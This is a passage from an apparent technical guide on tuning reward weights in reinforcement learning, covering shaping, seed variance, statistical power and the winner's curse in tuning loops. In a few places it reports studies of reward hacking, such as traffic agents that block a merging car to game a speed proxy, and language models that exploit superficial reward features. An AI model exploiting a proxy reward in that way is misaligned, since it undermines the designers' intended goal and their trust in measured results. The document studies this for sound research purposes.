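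### The same optimum, but different learning

The guarantee covers the optimal policy, but E[F(A(w))] depends on the policy the agent has reached when training stops, which a shaping term can still change. Many algorithms keep Q-values, estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the initial Q-values. Changing the weight is therefore like changing the agent's initial estimates, which can speed up or slow down learning.

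Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that had to cross a grid from one corner to the opposite one, with a potential that was a perfect guide to the goal. They added a constant to the potential of all non-terminal states, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and trained five agents per setting. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, agents learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched their initial Q-values. In another task, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, only two of the constants they tested led to reliable success. A designer who compared success rates at the end of training would have found large effects from a constant that cannot change the optimal policy.

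The effect may be much smaller elsewhere. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid to run, using three terms either directly or in potential-based form. The potential-based terms barely sped up learning, but rescaling them affected the results much less than rescaling the direct terms. (To keep training stable, Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the shaping terms, which technically gives up the guarantee.)

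### When agents become more capable

A correlation can also fail to carry over when the reward stays the same and only the agent changes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in simulations of traffic, COVID policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each a flawed version of a "true" reward, then trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

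Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward, and in four of these the true reward dropped suddenly as the networks grew. In one traffic task, the proxy replaced average commute time with average speed. Small networks slowed the other cars a little to let a car merge onto a highway. Large networks stopped the merging car on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast but left that car's passengers stuck.

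Four of the nine proxies had the right terms with the wrong weights, the case closest to weight tuning. Only one of these, which penalized lane changes too little, did harm as the networks grew. The length of training also mattered. In the Atari game, a proxy with too little weight on smooth movement rose together with the true reward at first, but the true reward fell as training went on, a problem that would not have been visible in logs from the early stage.

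Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes, both early in training and at the point of highest proxy reward. It was positive in most cases, including some where the agent went on to exploit the proxy. But very highly correlated pairs showed no such exploitation, and negatively correlated pairs showed the most. A moderate positive correlation is harder to use, partly because 30 episodes give an imprecise estimate. A measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.73.

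The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes with real quality, but later the model produces unfamiliar outputs whose scores depend mostly on superficial features. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' results, though a survey's general description is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

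### When a small change is safe

After a small change to a reward weight, the old correlations can still be a fair guide. A designer might rely on this because nobody raises a weight fiftyfold in one go, and after a small change the new policy should behave much like the old one. Lucas rejected a similar argument about economic policy, because some policy changes alter behaviour at once and even slow responses eventually have to be counted, but for reward weights the argument is correct in at least one case.

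When training language models, developers often penalise the model for drifting from its starting version. Let β be the strength of that penalty. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and drift, raising the weight on a component c by δ multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(δc/β), after which the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. For small δ, the success rate on a given prompt changes by approximately

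(δ/β) × Cov(c, success)

where Cov is the covariance between the component and success, over the answers that the current model gives to that prompt. A positive correlation then does predict an improvement, even if the component doesn't cause success. The small change makes the model choose more often among answers it already gives, and those with a high c are more often correct. Manheim and Garrabrant make a related point: when a measure and a goal share a cause, the measure can still be a valid proxy as long as one only selects on it and leaves the cause free to vary.

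The covariance must be computed across episodes that share a prompt or start state, because the agent cannot choose easier ones. In potential-based shaping with the final potential set to zero, every episode from a given start has the same total shaping reward, so this covariance is zero and the formula correctly predicts no change.

The block-pushing designer has less reason to trust the correlation. Each round starts training from scratch, and a new run may settle on a different way of pushing even with the same weights. Without a penalty on drift, a small change in a weight can also switch the agent from one behaviour to another, as at the smooth-motion weight of 3.2. Local correlations are more trustworthy when the designer continues training from the existing policy, keeps the new policy close to it and avoids weights near such a switch.

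A small change in the weight also has a small effect, which can be hard to detect. Suppose half of the answers succeed, the successful ones average 0.6 higher on the component, and δ/β is 0.1. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the success rate should rise by about 1.5 percentage points. With 100 episodes before the change and 100 after, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, not including random variation between training runs.

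## How many training runs does it take to tell a better weight from luck?

That 14-point margin covers only the luck in testing two policies, and training adds more. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares trained agents to laboratory rats. One training run is not enough to judge a reward weight, just as one rat's run through a maze is not enough to judge a breed.

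Suppose a designer trains n agents with the same weights and different seeds, then tests each agent in m episodes. Let p be the average success rate and σ the standard deviation of the agents' true success rates. The variance of the average measured score is approximately

σ²/n + p(1 − p)/(nm)

The left-hand part is luck in training and the right-hand part is luck in testing. More runs shrink both parts, but more episodes per run shrink only the luck in testing. When the designer compares two weights, the variance of the difference between their averages is the sum of the two averages' variances.

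Say σ is 5 percentage points, p is 50% and m is 100. With one run per weight, training and testing each contribute a variance of 25 squared points. That makes 50 for each weight and 100 for the difference, so the difference has a standard error of 10 points. Unlimited episodes would bring it down only to √50, or 7.1 points:

| Runs per weight | Standard error, 100 episodes per run | Standard error, unlimited episodes | Chance that a true 2-point gain looks like a loss, unlimited episodes |
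|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 26% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 13% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2% |

The block-pushing designer saw a rise from 42 to 51, which is 0.9 standard errors. If doubling the reaching weight had no effect, a gap of at least 9 points in either direction would still occur 37% of the time.

### Runs needed for a gain of a given size

Let V be the variance of a single run's measured score, σ² + p(1 − p)/m. With n runs per weight, the standard error of the difference is √(2V/n). A common rule is to believe a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which a useless change does 5% of the time, counting both directions. The designer also wants a good chance of noticing a real gain. For a statistical power of 80%, the true gain Δ has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard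 errors below its mean 20% of the time. Therefore

Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2V/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × V/Δ²

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training language models on small budgets, applies this formula to a measured spread of about 5 points between seeds. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per weight, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99.

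A spread calculated from measured scores, like Verma's, already includes the luck in testing. If the 5 points describe the true success rates instead, the designer has to add the testing part:

| True gain | Unlimited episodes per run | 1,000 episodes per run | 100 episodes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 18 | 32 |
| 3 points | 44 | 48 | 88 |
| 2 points | 99 | 108 | 197 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 episodes nearly halves the number of training runs, and in a simulator it is usually the cheaper option. Beyond that there is little left to gain. (The formula assumes that the designer knows the spread. Someone who has to estimate it from the same runs needs one or two more per weight.)

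Five training runs per weight, the number Ma and colleagues used for each final Eureka reward, give 80% power to detect a gain only if it is at least about 9 points with unlimited episodes, or 12.5 points with 100 episodes. Most adjustments to a single weight probably produce smaller gains.

The other way to reduce the number of runs is to reduce the spread. Because n is proportional to σ², cutting the standard deviation to a third cuts the runs to a ninth. Verma found a difference of about this size between two versions of a training setup. Results varied much less between seeds when the model was stored in 4-bit rather than 16-bit numbers, so the number of seeds needed for the same claim fell from 56 to about seven.

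### How many of the kept changes are real

The chance that a noticed gain is real depends not only on power, which is the chance of noticing a real gain, but also on how many of the designer's ideas work. Suppose a designer tries 100 changes, of which 20 raise the success rate by 5 points and 80 do nothing. The spread between runs is again 5 points, and each run gets 100 test episodes.

With one run per weight, the standard error is 10 points, so a real gain of 5 points looks like an improvement 69% of the time. A useless change does so 50% of the time. If the designer keeps whatever looks better, about 14 real gains and 40 useless changes survive, and 26% of the kept changes are real. Other rules do better:

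| Rule for keeping a change | Real gains kept, of 20 | Useless changes kept, of 80 | Share of kept changes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per weight, keep if better | 14 | 40 | 26% |
| Five runs per weight, keep if better | 17 | 40 | 30% |
| Five runs per weight, one-sided 5% test | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Sixteen runs per weight, one-sided 5% test | 13 | 4 | 76% |

More runs do not help much if the designer still keeps every change that looks better. Half of the useless changes will look better by chance, however many runs there are. With 20 real improvements and 80 useless changes, the designer would keep 40 useless ones, so real improvements could make up at most 20 of the 60 changes kept, or 33%, even with a thousand runs. A threshold removes most of the useless changes, and more runs help the real improvements pass it.

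These results depend heavily on the assumption that one change in five works. If one in 20 works, the share of real gains is 7% with one run and 40% with 16 runs and a test. If half of all changes work, the shares are 58% and 93%. A designer who makes well-founded changes can therefore use weaker tests than one who tries things at random.

One run per weight can still be a reasonable choice for a designer who wants a better agent and doesn't care why it is better. In this example, it finds as many real gains as 16 runs and a test, with a sixteenth of the training, and the useless changes it keeps do no damage. But the designer will come away with 40 false beliefs about what the terms do, and may apply them to the next task. And if 20 of the 80 useless changes instead lowered success by 5 points, the one-run rule would keep about six of them, while 16 runs with a test would keep almost none.

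Noise also exaggerates the gains that a designer notices. Under the one-run rule, the real improvements that are kept appear to add 10 points on average, twice their true size, and the useless changes that are kept appear to add 8, so the size of an observed rise is a poor way to tell them apart. For the block-pushing designer, the 9-point rise increases the probability of a real gain from 20% to 26%.

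A significance test does not remove the exaggeration when there are few runs. With five runs per weight, a difference has to exceed 7.4 points to pass the one-sided test, so a true 5-point gain that passes is always overestimated, by 5 points on average. With 16 runs, the average excess is 1.5 points. Small effects can even pass with the wrong sign. If the true gain is 2 points, a two-sided 5% test with five runs per weight gives a significant result in about 7% of experiments, and one in nine of those results has the wrong sign.

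### How large the spread is in practice

A spread of five percentage points in success rate between training runs is realistic for simulated robots. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports the variance between seeds for four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, averaged over several algorithms and many settings. These variances correspond to standard deviations of 5 to 7 points. The agents learned from a fixed dataset, so the spread may be larger for agents that also have to explore.

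*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) recounts an experiment from *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, in which Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm with ten seeds and identical settings, then averaged the results in two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. None of the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used more than five seeds, and some reported the average of only the best runs.

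Similarly, Colas and colleagues compared a program with itself on a simulated runner, using five seeds for each side, and a standard test found a significant difference (p = 0.031). When they compared two variants that were actually different, five seeds gave p = 0.1. They calculated that a test of this size would miss a difference as large as the observed one 51% of the time. With ten seeds the difference was clear (p = 0.0037).

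Testing on physical robots adds noise. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that, on a low-cost arm trained by imitation without a reward, the same saved policy scored differently when tested again. Results also varied with the seed. In one comparison, policies from two seeds both usually missed the ball at the first grasp, but one recovered and reached it in 7 of 10 episodes and the other in 2 of 20.

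For language models, recent measurements of the variation between training runs range from a fraction of a point to more than 7 points. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three reinforcement learning runs, and *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) finds a variation of the same size over three training runs. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains a 35-billion-parameter model to do machine-learning work with tools, reports a variation of 1.0 point for a reward based only on outcomes.

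Scores on individual tasks tend to vary more than averages. In the visual Sudoku experiments of *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), total accuracy differed by less than one point between three seeds, but the standard deviation at individual difficulty levels reached nearly 4 points. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents further train a small language model, most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, and the largest was 6.9, on code.

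Variation between training runs can also differ widely across tasks in the same study. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to optimise an image that serves as a prompt. On four tasks the standard deviation was 1.7 to 3.1 points, but on a tool-use task the results from three seeds ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%. The seed changed only the order of the prompts and the random sampling of answers.

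All of these language-model figures come from three runs, which is too few to measure a spread. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half the measured value to six times as much. A designer can't borrow a figure from somewhere else either because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, variance depends on the model, the tasks and the evaluation together.

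Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot study of at least 20 runs to estimate the spread of results between runs. A pilot of five runs underestimates the spread slightly on average, and can easily underestimate it by 40%. In their example, an error that large leads an experimenter to plan seven runs when 17 are needed. Twenty runs is a lot for a large language model, but a designer who tunes one task for weeks can pool estimates of the spread from every reward weight used in more than one run.

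### A reward bonus whose effect changed sign

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. One reward gave 1 for a correct decision. The other added a bonus of 0.3 to a correct decision if the second half of the model's reasoning had changed the decision. The bonus was supposed to make the model rely more on its written reasoning.

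To measure that reliance, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway and counted how often the decision changed, then did the same with neutral filler in place of the reasoning. If filler changes more decisions than the cut does, the content of the reasoning matters. They trained three runs with each reward:

| Run | Reliance on reasoning, accuracy reward | Reliance on reasoning, with bonus | Difference |
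|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.034 |
| 2 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.063 | −0.047 |

A researcher who ran only the second pair would report a large benefit from the bonus, and one who ran only the third would report harm. The average difference is 0.056, with a standard error of 0.054, so this experiment is too noisy to show whether the bonus has any effect.

Troublingly, a statistical test on the evaluation examples gave a significant result for every one of the six runs, including the one with the negative sign. For each run, the test correctly showed that the trained model relied on its reasoning, or did the opposite, beyond the sampled examples, but it could not show what the reward would do in another run. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run, not the example, is the unit for comparing rewards.

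The same thing happens without reinforcement learning. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that more fine-tuning data made a significant difference with the original seed, but the difference disappeared after retraining with three new seeds.

### When a few runs are enough

Not every comparison needs dozens of runs. The formula depends only on the ratio of the gain to the spread, so a handful of runs is enough when the gain is several times the spread. Designers often work on rewards that fail completely, and in those cases the gain from a better weight can be very large.

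Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, measured how much of the variation comes from the reward and how much from luck. For each of four tasks they took five rewards written by a language model and five seeds, and trained an agent for all 25 combinations. Two tasks were grid worlds in which the agent gets the task's own reward only at the end. The other two were continuous control tasks, a simulated arm that reaches for a target and a one-legged hopper. The variance in performance divided up as follows:

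| Task | Choice of reward | Seed, same effect under every reward | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door (grid) | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Key in a corridor (grid) | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reaching arm | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The seed column includes only the part of a seed's effect that is the same under all five rewards. If a seed helps under one reward and hurts under another, the remainder column includes that difference. For a designer with one fixed reward, both columns are run-to-run variance. Their sum is 4% in the key-and-door task, 50% in the corridor, 81% for the arm and 93% for the hopper.

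In the key-and-door task, one run per reward is nearly always enough. In a separate comparison on that task, the standard deviation was 0.3 percentage points across ten runs under one reward and 47.5 points across runs under ten different rewards. The second figure is close to the largest possible for percentages, so most rewards must have either worked almost perfectly or failed almost completely.

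For the hopper, a ranking of rewards based on one run each would be mostly luck. However, only the key-and-door result is firm. The 95% interval for the reward's share is 66 to 100% in that task, 0 to 90% in the corridor, and 0 to 63% for the hopper.

The rewards that Wang and colleagues compared were separately written programs, and some contained mistakes. Two versions of one reward that differ by a factor of two in a single weight will usually perform much more similarly, so luck will account for more of the difference between their results. A few runs are enough to find a reward that works at all, but fine-tuning its weights usually takes many more.

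A simple check, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, is whether every run with the new weight beats every run with the old one. If the weight makes no difference, the chance of this is 1 in 6 with two runs per weight, 1 in 20 with three, and 1 in 70 with four. In *MLToolBench*, all three runs of the proposed training method beat all three runs with the outcome-only reward on tasks like those in training, with an average advantage of 20.8 points.

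### Runs that fail outright

A training run often either works or doesn't, but the formulas so far treat luck as a shift of a few points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used imitation of examples, not reinforcement learning, to fine-tune language models to reason in Greek. For several weeks they attributed small differences in accuracy to the training data, and they built five more datasets to improve the score. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

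Every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the gap between the best and the worst of these runs. Using the standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per configuration, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, both more than they could run.

The three scores look more like two normal runs and one breakdown than ordinary scatter. In the low run, 41% of answers lacked the requested format, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Colas and colleagues also suspected two clusters of outcomes in their data. They drew pairs of small samples from 42 runs of a single algorithm and tested each pair for a difference. With five runs in each sample, the bootstrap, a common test, gave a false alarm about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which requires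 stronger evidence when samples are small, came closer to 5%, so Colas and colleagues recommend it.

Suppose the block-pushing arm reaches a 60% success rate in four out of five training runs and never learns to push in the fifth. The average success rate is then 48%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. About half of designers who train three agents will see no failed run and conclude that the setup is stable. Those who see one may blame it on the last reward weight they changed.

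In such a case the average doesn't show whether a new weight changed how often runs fail or how well the other runs do. Detecting a 5-point change in it would also take about 360 runs per weight. It makes more sense to count the failed runs and compare success rates among the others separately. Even so, showing that a new weight reduces failures from one run in five to one in 20 takes about 75 runs per weight. Learning curves may help more if they show at what point the failed runs got stuck.

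### Using the same seeds for both weights

Designers can try to cancel some of the luck by training with the same seeds under both weights and comparing the runs in pairs. If the scores of paired runs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference becomes

2V(1 − ρ)/n

With a correlation of 0.5, half as many runs would be enough, but a shared seed does not guarantee any correlation. Both agents start with the same initial settings and the same first random numbers. After a few updates they act differently, and the same random number then leads to different events.

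The decomposition by Wang and colleagues gives a rough estimate of ρ, because the seed column in their table measures the luck that carries over from one reward to another. Dividing it by the total luck gives a correlation of about 0.3 for the arm and the hopper, and zero in the grid worlds. Pairing would then save roughly 30% of the runs in continuous control, though the intervals are wide enough to include no saving.

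Results for language models are mixed. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a standard algorithm with a variant that gives more credit for rare correct solutions. In three pairs of runs, one pair per seed, the variant raised the share of competition problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. The standard error of the average gain is 0.6 points if the runs are compared within pairs and 2.3 if the pairing is ignored. The share solved at the first attempt changed by −0.1, 1.0 and −0.5 points, so whether the variant helped on this measure depended on the seed. The main experiment used the second seed, which was the most favourable on both measures.

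In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, on the other hand, pairing did not help. The gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points varied slightly more than expected from unrelated runs. Three pairs are too few to estimate a correlation, so either result could be a coincidence. A designer may as well pair runs, since it takes no extra work, but it is safer to plan the number of runs as if pairing won't help.

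Using a single seed for everything does not work. The results repeat, but only because the luck is the same each time. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) shows how misleading this can be, in a study where a language model improves programs by evolutionary search. The standard deviation was 0.19 solved tasks across four repetitions from one fixed set of starting programs, but 2.24 with a new set each time. The study therefore ran both methods from the same several starting sets.

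Testing both policies from the same start positions is more dependable. In the earlier example, episodes succeeded 80% of the time from near starts and 20% from far starts. If both policies face the same mixture of starts, chance differences in the mixture no longer affect the comparison, and the testing part of the variance falls from 25 to 16 for 100 episodes. With one training run per weight, this reduces the standard error from 10 to about 9 points, which is useful but doesn't reduce the luck in training.

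### Tasks and attempts in language-model environments

In the block-pushing task, every episode has a new start position. A language model, however, usually makes several attempts at each of a limited number of problems, and attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Counting these attempts as independent makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Suppose a model attempts 30 problems 32 times each, with an average success rate of 50%. If the 960 attempts were independent, the standard error would be 1.6 points. But if some problems are easy and some nearly impossible, so that the success rate has a standard deviation of 40 points between problems, the standard error of the model's estimated success rate on problems of this kind is 7.4 points. The 960 attempts then contain about as much information as 46 independent ones.

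*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates such sources of variation for agents in a grid world, with 30 training seeds per architecture and shared test maps. The same approach works for language models, with problems in place of maps. For s training runs, t problems and r attempts at each problem, the variance of the average score is

σ²(run)/s + σ²(problem)/t + σ²(run × problem)/(st) + σ²(attempt)/(str)

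The third part arises because one run may do well on problems where another does poorly. More attempts reduce only the last part. Comparing two weights on the same problems cancels out the problems' general difficulty, but a weight may still help on some problems and hurt on others. A gain on 30 problems may therefore not appear on 30 new ones, however many attempts the designer adds. For the same reason, related problems, such as several bugs from one code base, should count as a group.

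Test sets this small are common. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each without retraining. With one attempt per problem, the standard deviation between tests was 5 to 15 points, and the variation was greatest on two competition sets with 30 and 40 problems. On the 30-problem set, one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 points. Averaging over 32 attempts per problem greatly reduces the noise from testing. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* did this on a set of 30 problems and found a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points between repeated tests of the same model.

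While training a model to answer questions with a search engine, Verma chose between saved versions using about 36 questions per dataset. One version scored 66.7% on trivia questions and 41.7% on real search queries, but only 55.6% and 35.0% when tested on 500 questions per dataset. The order of several similar versions also changed, although the version that had looked best overall remained the best.

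The 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. The 16-point margin is far larger than the differences between neighbouring versions. Chance alone could explain the drops, and a version chosen for its high score is more likely to drop than to rise on a second test.

Scores differed even between larger tests. Verma later retested the best version, again on 500 questions per dataset, and got an overall average of 23.1% instead of 30.8%. A gap of nearly 8 points is too large to come from chance in the choice of questions. The two tests may have differed in the questions, the description of the search tool, the rule for extracting answers or the saved version itself, and Verma has not been able to establish which. If someone had changed a reward weight between the two tests, the gap would have looked like a large, well-measured effect of that change.

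## How does repeated tuning turn noise into apparent progress?

The calculations so far assumed a single comparison chosen in advance. In practice, a designer tries several weights, keeps the best and continues from there, deciding along the way what to measure, which runs to count and when to stop. Each of these steps adds another chance of mistaking noise for progress.

### The best of several equally good rewards

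Suppose a designer trains one agent under each of K rewards, and all K are equally good. The measured scores then differ only by luck. Each score is μ + eZ, where μ is the true average success rate, e is the standard deviation of the noise in one score, and Z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The designer keeps the reward with the highest score. On average that score is too high by eκ, where κ is the expected value of the largest of K draws:

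κ = ∫ z × K φ(z) Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

Here φ(z) is the normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw falls below z. Any of the K draws can be the largest, and the other K − 1 must all fall below it.

In the block-pushing task, one run's measured score has a variance of 50 squared points, so e is 7.1 points:

| Identical rewards tried | κ | Winner's score is too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.0 points |
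| 4 | 1.03 | 7.3 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 12.5 points |
| 80 | 2.43 | 17.2 points |

The best of 16 identical rewards therefore seems 12.5 points better than it is. This bias is known as the winner's curse, and Patterson and colleagues call it maximization bias. They point out that a researcher can report ever higher performance for an unchanged algorithm just by trying more settings.

Usually the rewards do differ. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of s, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), and the winner leads the average by κ√(s² + e²). Only a share s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real. For 16 rewards with one run each:

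| True spread between rewards | Winner's measured lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 2 points | 13.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| 5 points | 15.3 | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| 20 points | 37.5 | 33.3 | 4.2 |

Early in a search, when some rewards fail completely and others work, the bottom row is the better guide. Once the designer is only adjusting weights, one of the upper rows is more realistic. The measured lead is nearly the same in the first three rows, so its size is a poor indicator of how much of it is real.

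Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism regressional Goodhart. Selecting on a measure also selects for the errors in it, even without a confounder or an agent that exploits its reward. If all scores are equally noisy, the highest-scoring candidate is still the best choice, but it will probably perform worse than its score.

### One change at a time

A designer who tests changes one at a time, instead of comparing 16 rewards at once, can run into the same problem more slowly. Suppose the designer makes 20 changes in a row, none of which has any effect. Each time, they train one agent and keep the change if the agent beats the best score so far. After 20 rounds, the best score is the highest of 21 draws, which is on average about 13 points above the true success rate. The designer's notebook shows success rising from 42% to 55% through two or three kept changes, each judged by comparing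 just two scores.

The designer could discover that the progress is false by retraining under the current weights in every round. The designer would then keep about ten of the 20 useless changes, each with an apparent gain of 8 points. Those gains would add up to 80 points, but the success rate would still be around 42%.

Eureka also keeps its highest score so far without retesting it during the search, but the final result comes from five new runs, so lucky scores in the search don't inflate it. Ma and colleagues still introduced some selection by scoring each of those runs by the best of ten saved policies. If ten policies were equally good and each test had a standard error of 5 points, the best would look 7.7 points too good on average. They used ten policies for every method, which is fair, but the rule still favours rewards whose policies fluctuate more.

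*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects at more levels. Its system sets the weights partly by correlating each component's values with the performance curve during training. Training time can confound this correlation, and the winner's curse can inflate it because the system calculates it at several time lags and keeps the highest. The system then returns the best reward from three complete searches of 27 training runs each.

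In tests on three tasks, the reward that scored highest in the full system's search also did best in the final test. Versions of the system with parts removed often produced rewards that did well in the search but worse in the final test. Liu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, but it may also be because the final training was nearly seven times as long. The correlations may still be useful, since results were worse on all three tasks when the language model chose the weights alone, though they varied widely between seeds.

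### Choices made after seeing the results

Luck can also enter through decisions that don't feel like selection. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, call these researcher degrees of freedom. A reward designer has plenty:

| Choice | How it can make a useless change look good |
|---|---|
| Term | The designer changes three terms in separate runs and discusses only the one that seemed to help |
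| Metric | Success didn't rise, but blocks ended closer to the target |
| Checkpoint | The designer tests several saved policies from the new run and only the last one from the old run |
| Seeds | A disappointing first run becomes a "trial run" and doesn't count |
| Training length | The learning curves cross, and the designer compares them where the new weight is ahead |
| Stopping point | The designer adds runs until the difference looks convincing |
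| Failed runs | The designer blames a failure on the simulator and drops the run |

Dropping failed runs can have a large effect. For the arm that never learns to push in one run out of five, it raises the average from 48% to 60%. If the designer drops failed runs only for the new weight, that weight gains 12 points.

Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect for each of several choices a researcher might make. The test should have given a false positive 5% of the time. The rate rose to 9.5% when the researcher could choose between two related measures and their average, and to 7.7% when the researcher added ten observations per group whenever the first 20 gave no significant result. It was 11.7% with flexible adjustment for gender and 12.6% with the freedom to drop one of three conditions. A researcher who used all four freedoms found a significant effect 60.7%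 of the time.

Checking too often can produce false positives by itself. In another simulation, the researcher started with ten observations per group, tested after every additional one, and stopped at 50 or at the first significant result. This gave a false positive 22% of the time. A designer who adds one seed at a time until the new reward weight looks better is doing the same thing.

Simmons and colleagues showed how far this can go in a real experiment with 20 students. Those who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard another song, after adjusting for their fathers' ages (p = 0.040). The data and the test were genuine, but the researchers had flexibility in decisions such as which adjustment to use and when to stop collecting data.

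### Why a single comparison can still be a selected one

A designer can raise the false-alarm rate without trying seven analyses and picking the best. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish "fishing", where a researcher runs many tests and reports the best, from a more common situation in which the researcher runs one test but would have run a different one on different data. The false-alarm rate depends on what the researcher would have done with every dataset that could have occurred.

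For example, a theory might predict that Democrats and Republicans respond differently to a maths problem depending on whether it is about health care or the military. If the effect appears only among men, the researcher can explain it by saying that men are more ideological, or if it appears only among women, that women may be more sensitive to context. Either analysis would be reasonable, and the researcher needs to run only one of them.

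The block-pushing designer can follow the same path. After doubling the reaching weight, they check the success rate and stop if it has risen. If it hasn't, they look at far starts, where a reaching incentive ought to matter most. If those show no improvement either, they check how close the blocks came to the target. If the three measures were independent, a useless change would look good on at least one of them seven times out of eight. They come from the same episodes, so the real figure is lower, though still above one half. In half of all cases, the designer stops at the first measure and can truthfully say they made only one comparison.

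A designer can use old episodes to choose what to change without biasing the comparison, as long as the comparison uses new training runs. Here, the designer changed the reaching weight because of what the old episodes looked like, and might have changed the effort weight if they had looked different. Bias arises when the results of the new runs influence how the designer judges them.

### A tuning loop with a held-out check

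*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures how far a loop's scores drift from true performance. The loops edit a language model's written instruction, not a reward. In each round, a model reads the current instruction and four mistakes, then writes four new versions. The loop scores these on the same small set of test items every round, and the best one replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 items that the loop did not use for selection.

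Their model of this "keep-if-better" step is

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

The shared error comes mostly from the current instruction's score, because the loop compares all four candidates against it. This error doesn't affect which candidate wins, but it does affect whether the winner looks like an improvement. Likewise, if the old reward weights had an unlucky training run, every new weight will look good by comparison.

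The noise in each candidate's own score produces the winner's curse. Requiring a positive gain makes it worse when most changes are harmful, because a harmful change passes only if noise raises its score enough to outweigh the harm. If a single candidate is truly worse by one standard error but is accepted, its measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average.

Most changes were harmful. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of new versions improved on the current one, depending on the model and task. With 16 items, 1 to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the other candidates was real. The model predicted this share well across nine settings.

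Hu and Tang then wrote down their hypotheses and ran a larger study with eight seeds per setting. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), classifying messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In the table, the inflation is the loop's final score minus accuracy on the held-out items:

| Model size (parameters) and task | Real gain, 16 items | Inflation, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Inflation, 256 items |
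|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

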